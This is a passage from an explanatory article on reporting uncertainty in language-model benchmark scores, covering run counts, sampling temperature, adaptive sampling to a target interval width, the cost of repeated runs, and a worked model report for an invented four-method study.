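Official evaluations already use confidence intervals. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint assessment by the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, includes a chart with 95% confidence intervals for success rates at turning known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. The chart's description does not specify whether the intervals reflect uncertainty about new runs, new tasks or both. In its own statistical report, NIST separates these kinds of uncertainty and demonstrates the calculations on 22 language models and three benchmarks.

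### What papers report

Bjarnason and colleagues describe a single run per task as standard practice for AI agents in research papers, model releases and leaderboards. They also observe, without giving a count, that papers too rarely state how many runs a score is based on.

Hochlehnert and colleagues provide exact figures for a smaller field. They list the settings with which the developers of 21 open reasoning models obtained their published scores on AIME'24, the set of 30 maths problems:

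| Sampling temperature | Models | Answers generated per question |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 for three models, 64 for two |
| 0.4 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 11 | 5 for one model, 16 for two, 32 for three, 64 for five |
| 0.7 | 3 | 5 |
| Not given | 1 | Not given |

If single runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error from run noise is 5 points with one answer per question and 0.6 points with 64. A table that copies these scores from the original papers therefore combines precise and very imprecise numbers. The maximum answer length also varied, from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens, which matters for models that write long chains of reasoning.

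Settings are more consistent among the most directly comparable models. Seven models with published settings are further-trained versions of the same small DeepSeek model, and all seven used a temperature of 0.6 and the same maximum length. Differences in temperature therefore can't explain the gaps between their scores, but the number of answers per question ranged from 5 to 64.

Scores can also vary with hardware. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran each of two models on five computing clusters, and AIME'24 scores varied by up to 8 points for an OpenRS model and 6 points for a larger DeepSeek model. Part of this is probably run noise, since five averages of ten runs would typically span almost 4 points even on identical machines.

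### Sampling until the interval is narrow enough

*SafeLLM4SE*, published in September 2026, replaces a fixed number of runs with a target precision:

1. The researcher chooses a minimum number of runs, a maximum width for the confidence interval and a budget in tokens.
2. After the minimum number of runs, the software calculates the interval.
3. If the interval is too wide, the software adds one run and recalculates, until the interval is narrow enough or the budget is spent.

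The accompanying reporting standard covers the score, its variation across runs and its confidence interval. It also covers the stopping rule, exact model version, temperature, prompts, date and number of tokens. It has no rule for ranking methods across several benchmarks.

The case study compares two language models on HumanEval's 164 programming problems. It used a minimum of 30 runs, a maximum width of 1 percentage point and an unlimited budget. It set the temperature high, at 2.0, to make the variation easier to see, so the scores do not show how the models perform in normal use.

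| | gemini-3.1-flash-lite | qwen2.5-coder:7b |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 30 | 67 |
| Mean score | 93.4% | 82.4% |
| Standard deviation across runs | 1.1 points | 2.0 points |
| 95% interval for the mean | 92.9% to 93.8% | 81.9% to 82.9% |
| Tokens generated | 2.54 million | 2.64 million |

The less consistent Qwen model needed more runs, as intended. Gemini got the minimum number of runs, because about 19 would have been enough to meet the target.

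But 97 runs were far more than were needed to compare the two models. Gemini led by 11.0 points, with an interval of 10.3 to 11.6, and its worst run was better than Qwen's best. With the same standard deviations, three runs of each model would typically have given a lead of 11 ± 4 points. A team that only wants to know which model is better should set a target width for the interval around the difference between them. It should not stop as soon as the difference is significant, because checking after every run makes a false positive more likely.

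The intervals also treat the 164 problems as fixed. If the problems are independent, the published figures imply an interval of about ± 3.2 points for Gemini's performance on similar problems, eight times as wide as the printed one. Gemini's lead would still exceed its margin of error, at 11.0 ± 5.3 points, even if the problems that were hard for one model were unrelated to those that were hard for the other.

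Adaptive sampling can also stop too soon when the minimum number of runs is small, because the interval looks narrow if the early results happen to lie close together. This is unlikely to matter much with a minimum of 30 runs, but with a minimum of three it would often make the results look more precise than they are. *SafeLLM4SE* recommends assessing the stopping rule and the interval's coverage together.

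### The case against stricter rules

The main objection is cost. The coding experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues used 25.58 billion tokens in 120 runs of the benchmark, or about 213 million per run. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point gain between two agents takes about ten runs of each, or 4.3 billion tokens. Detecting a 5-point gain takes only three runs of each, or 1.3 billion. A uniform minimum of ten runs would more than triple the tokens needed to detect the larger gain, and it would be hardest on research groups with small budgets. In the invented study, it would raise the total from 72 runs to 240, and ten runs would still be too few to reliably detect a 1-point difference between A and B in a single cell.

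Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, objects to the "statistics creep" in the NeurIPS checklist, which added a reference to statistical significance in 2023 and detailed instructions about error bars in 2024. Recht agrees that it is worth checking whether a result is stable, and notes that training a neural network to classify data can be stable while reinforcement learning on simulated robots can be wildly variable. This difference is a reason to let the number of runs depend on the experiment, but it doesn't justify failing to report it.

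Authors can report much of the information that guidelines ask for without extra experiments. They already know how many runs they did, what they repeated and whether a "±" is a standard deviation. Even after a single run, they can use Miller's formulas to calculate a standard error from the answers to individual questions. Bjarnason and colleagues acknowledge that repeated runs take more resources but consider them essential, especially when improvements are small.

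Authors who can't do enough runs can also make a weaker claim and report that two methods are too close to separate. Unlike a competition, a paper doesn't have to choose a winner. Pavão notes that competitions sometimes award cash prizes to winners whose scores are not significantly better than their rivals'.

### A model report of the invented study

Suppose that each benchmark in the invented study has 100 questions, and that the team chose a temperature of 0.6 for all methods before the first run. A one-line summary of the results would be true but misleading:

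> B achieves the best average rank.

A better report would start with the full table, with ranks in brackets:

| Benchmark | Backbone | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | X | 62 (1) | 61 (2) | 55 (3) | 50 (4) |
| Maths | Y | 71 (1) | 70 (2) | 66 (3) | 60 (4) |
| Code | X | 48 (1) | 47 (2) | 40 (3) | 39 (4) |
| Code | Y | 55 (1) | 54 (2) | 50 (3) | 45 (4) |
| Safety | X | 60 (4) | 80 (1) | 75 (2) | 70 (3) |
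| Safety | Y | 64 (4) | 84 (1) | 78 (2) | 71 (3) |

> Each score is the mean of three runs. In every run, the team trained the backbone afresh, and the resulting model answered all 100 questions once at a temperature of 0.6. The standard deviation across runs was 2 points in every cell.

It would then give B's lead over each of the other methods, averaged over the two backbones:

| Benchmark | B minus A | B minus C | B minus D |
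|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | −1.0 | +5.0 | +10.5 |
| Code | −1.0 | +5.5 | +8.5 |
| Safety | +20.0 | +5.5 | +11.5 |
| All three | +6.0 | +5.3 | +10.2 |

> The 95% intervals are ± 2.4 points for each benchmark and ± 1.4 points for the mean of the three. They assume independent, normally distributed run noise with the same standard deviation in every cell. They cover new runs on the same questions, but not new questions or benchmarks. Before seeing the results, the team decided to rank the methods by mean score, because it needs one model for all three tasks and considers a point equally valuable on each. This gives the order B, C, A, D. Ranking by average rank gives B, A, C, D, and ranking by the number of rivals a method beats in most cells gives A, B, C, D. B is better than C and D on all three benchmarks, and 20 points better than A on safety. The study cannot show whether A or B is better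 on maths and code. Three benchmarks and two backbones are too few to predict the order on others.

A team that has kept the answers to individual questions should also give intervals for new questions. If the question part of the variance is 0.015, as in the earlier example, and the questions affect both backbones in the same way, the interval for each benchmark grows from ± 2.4 to about ± 3.4 points. B's leads over C and D are still larger than 3.4 points.

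Apart from this last calculation, the report needs nothing beyond the 72 scores the team already has and a record of its settings. Each item prevents a particular mistake:

| Item | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Scores and ranks in every cell | Assuming that B is best everywhere, when A comes first in four of the six cells |
| Results for all four methods | Overlooking that B's lead in average rank depends on C and D; without them, A leads by 1.33 to 1.67 |
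| What each run repeated | Assuming that the team trained once and repeated only the answers |
| Number of runs and standard deviation | Reading "± 2" as a confidence interval, when three runs give ± 5 points for a single cell |
| Temperature | Comparing the scores with those from another paper that used a different setting |
| Differences with intervals | Treating A's one-point leads as established, or dismissing B's lead over C because their separate intervals overlap |
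| The main rule and the reason for it | Choosing whichever rule favours the team's own method after seeing the results |
| The order under other rules | Believing that every reasonable summary puts B first |
| A claim with stated limits | Expecting B to win on a translation benchmark or with a third backbone |
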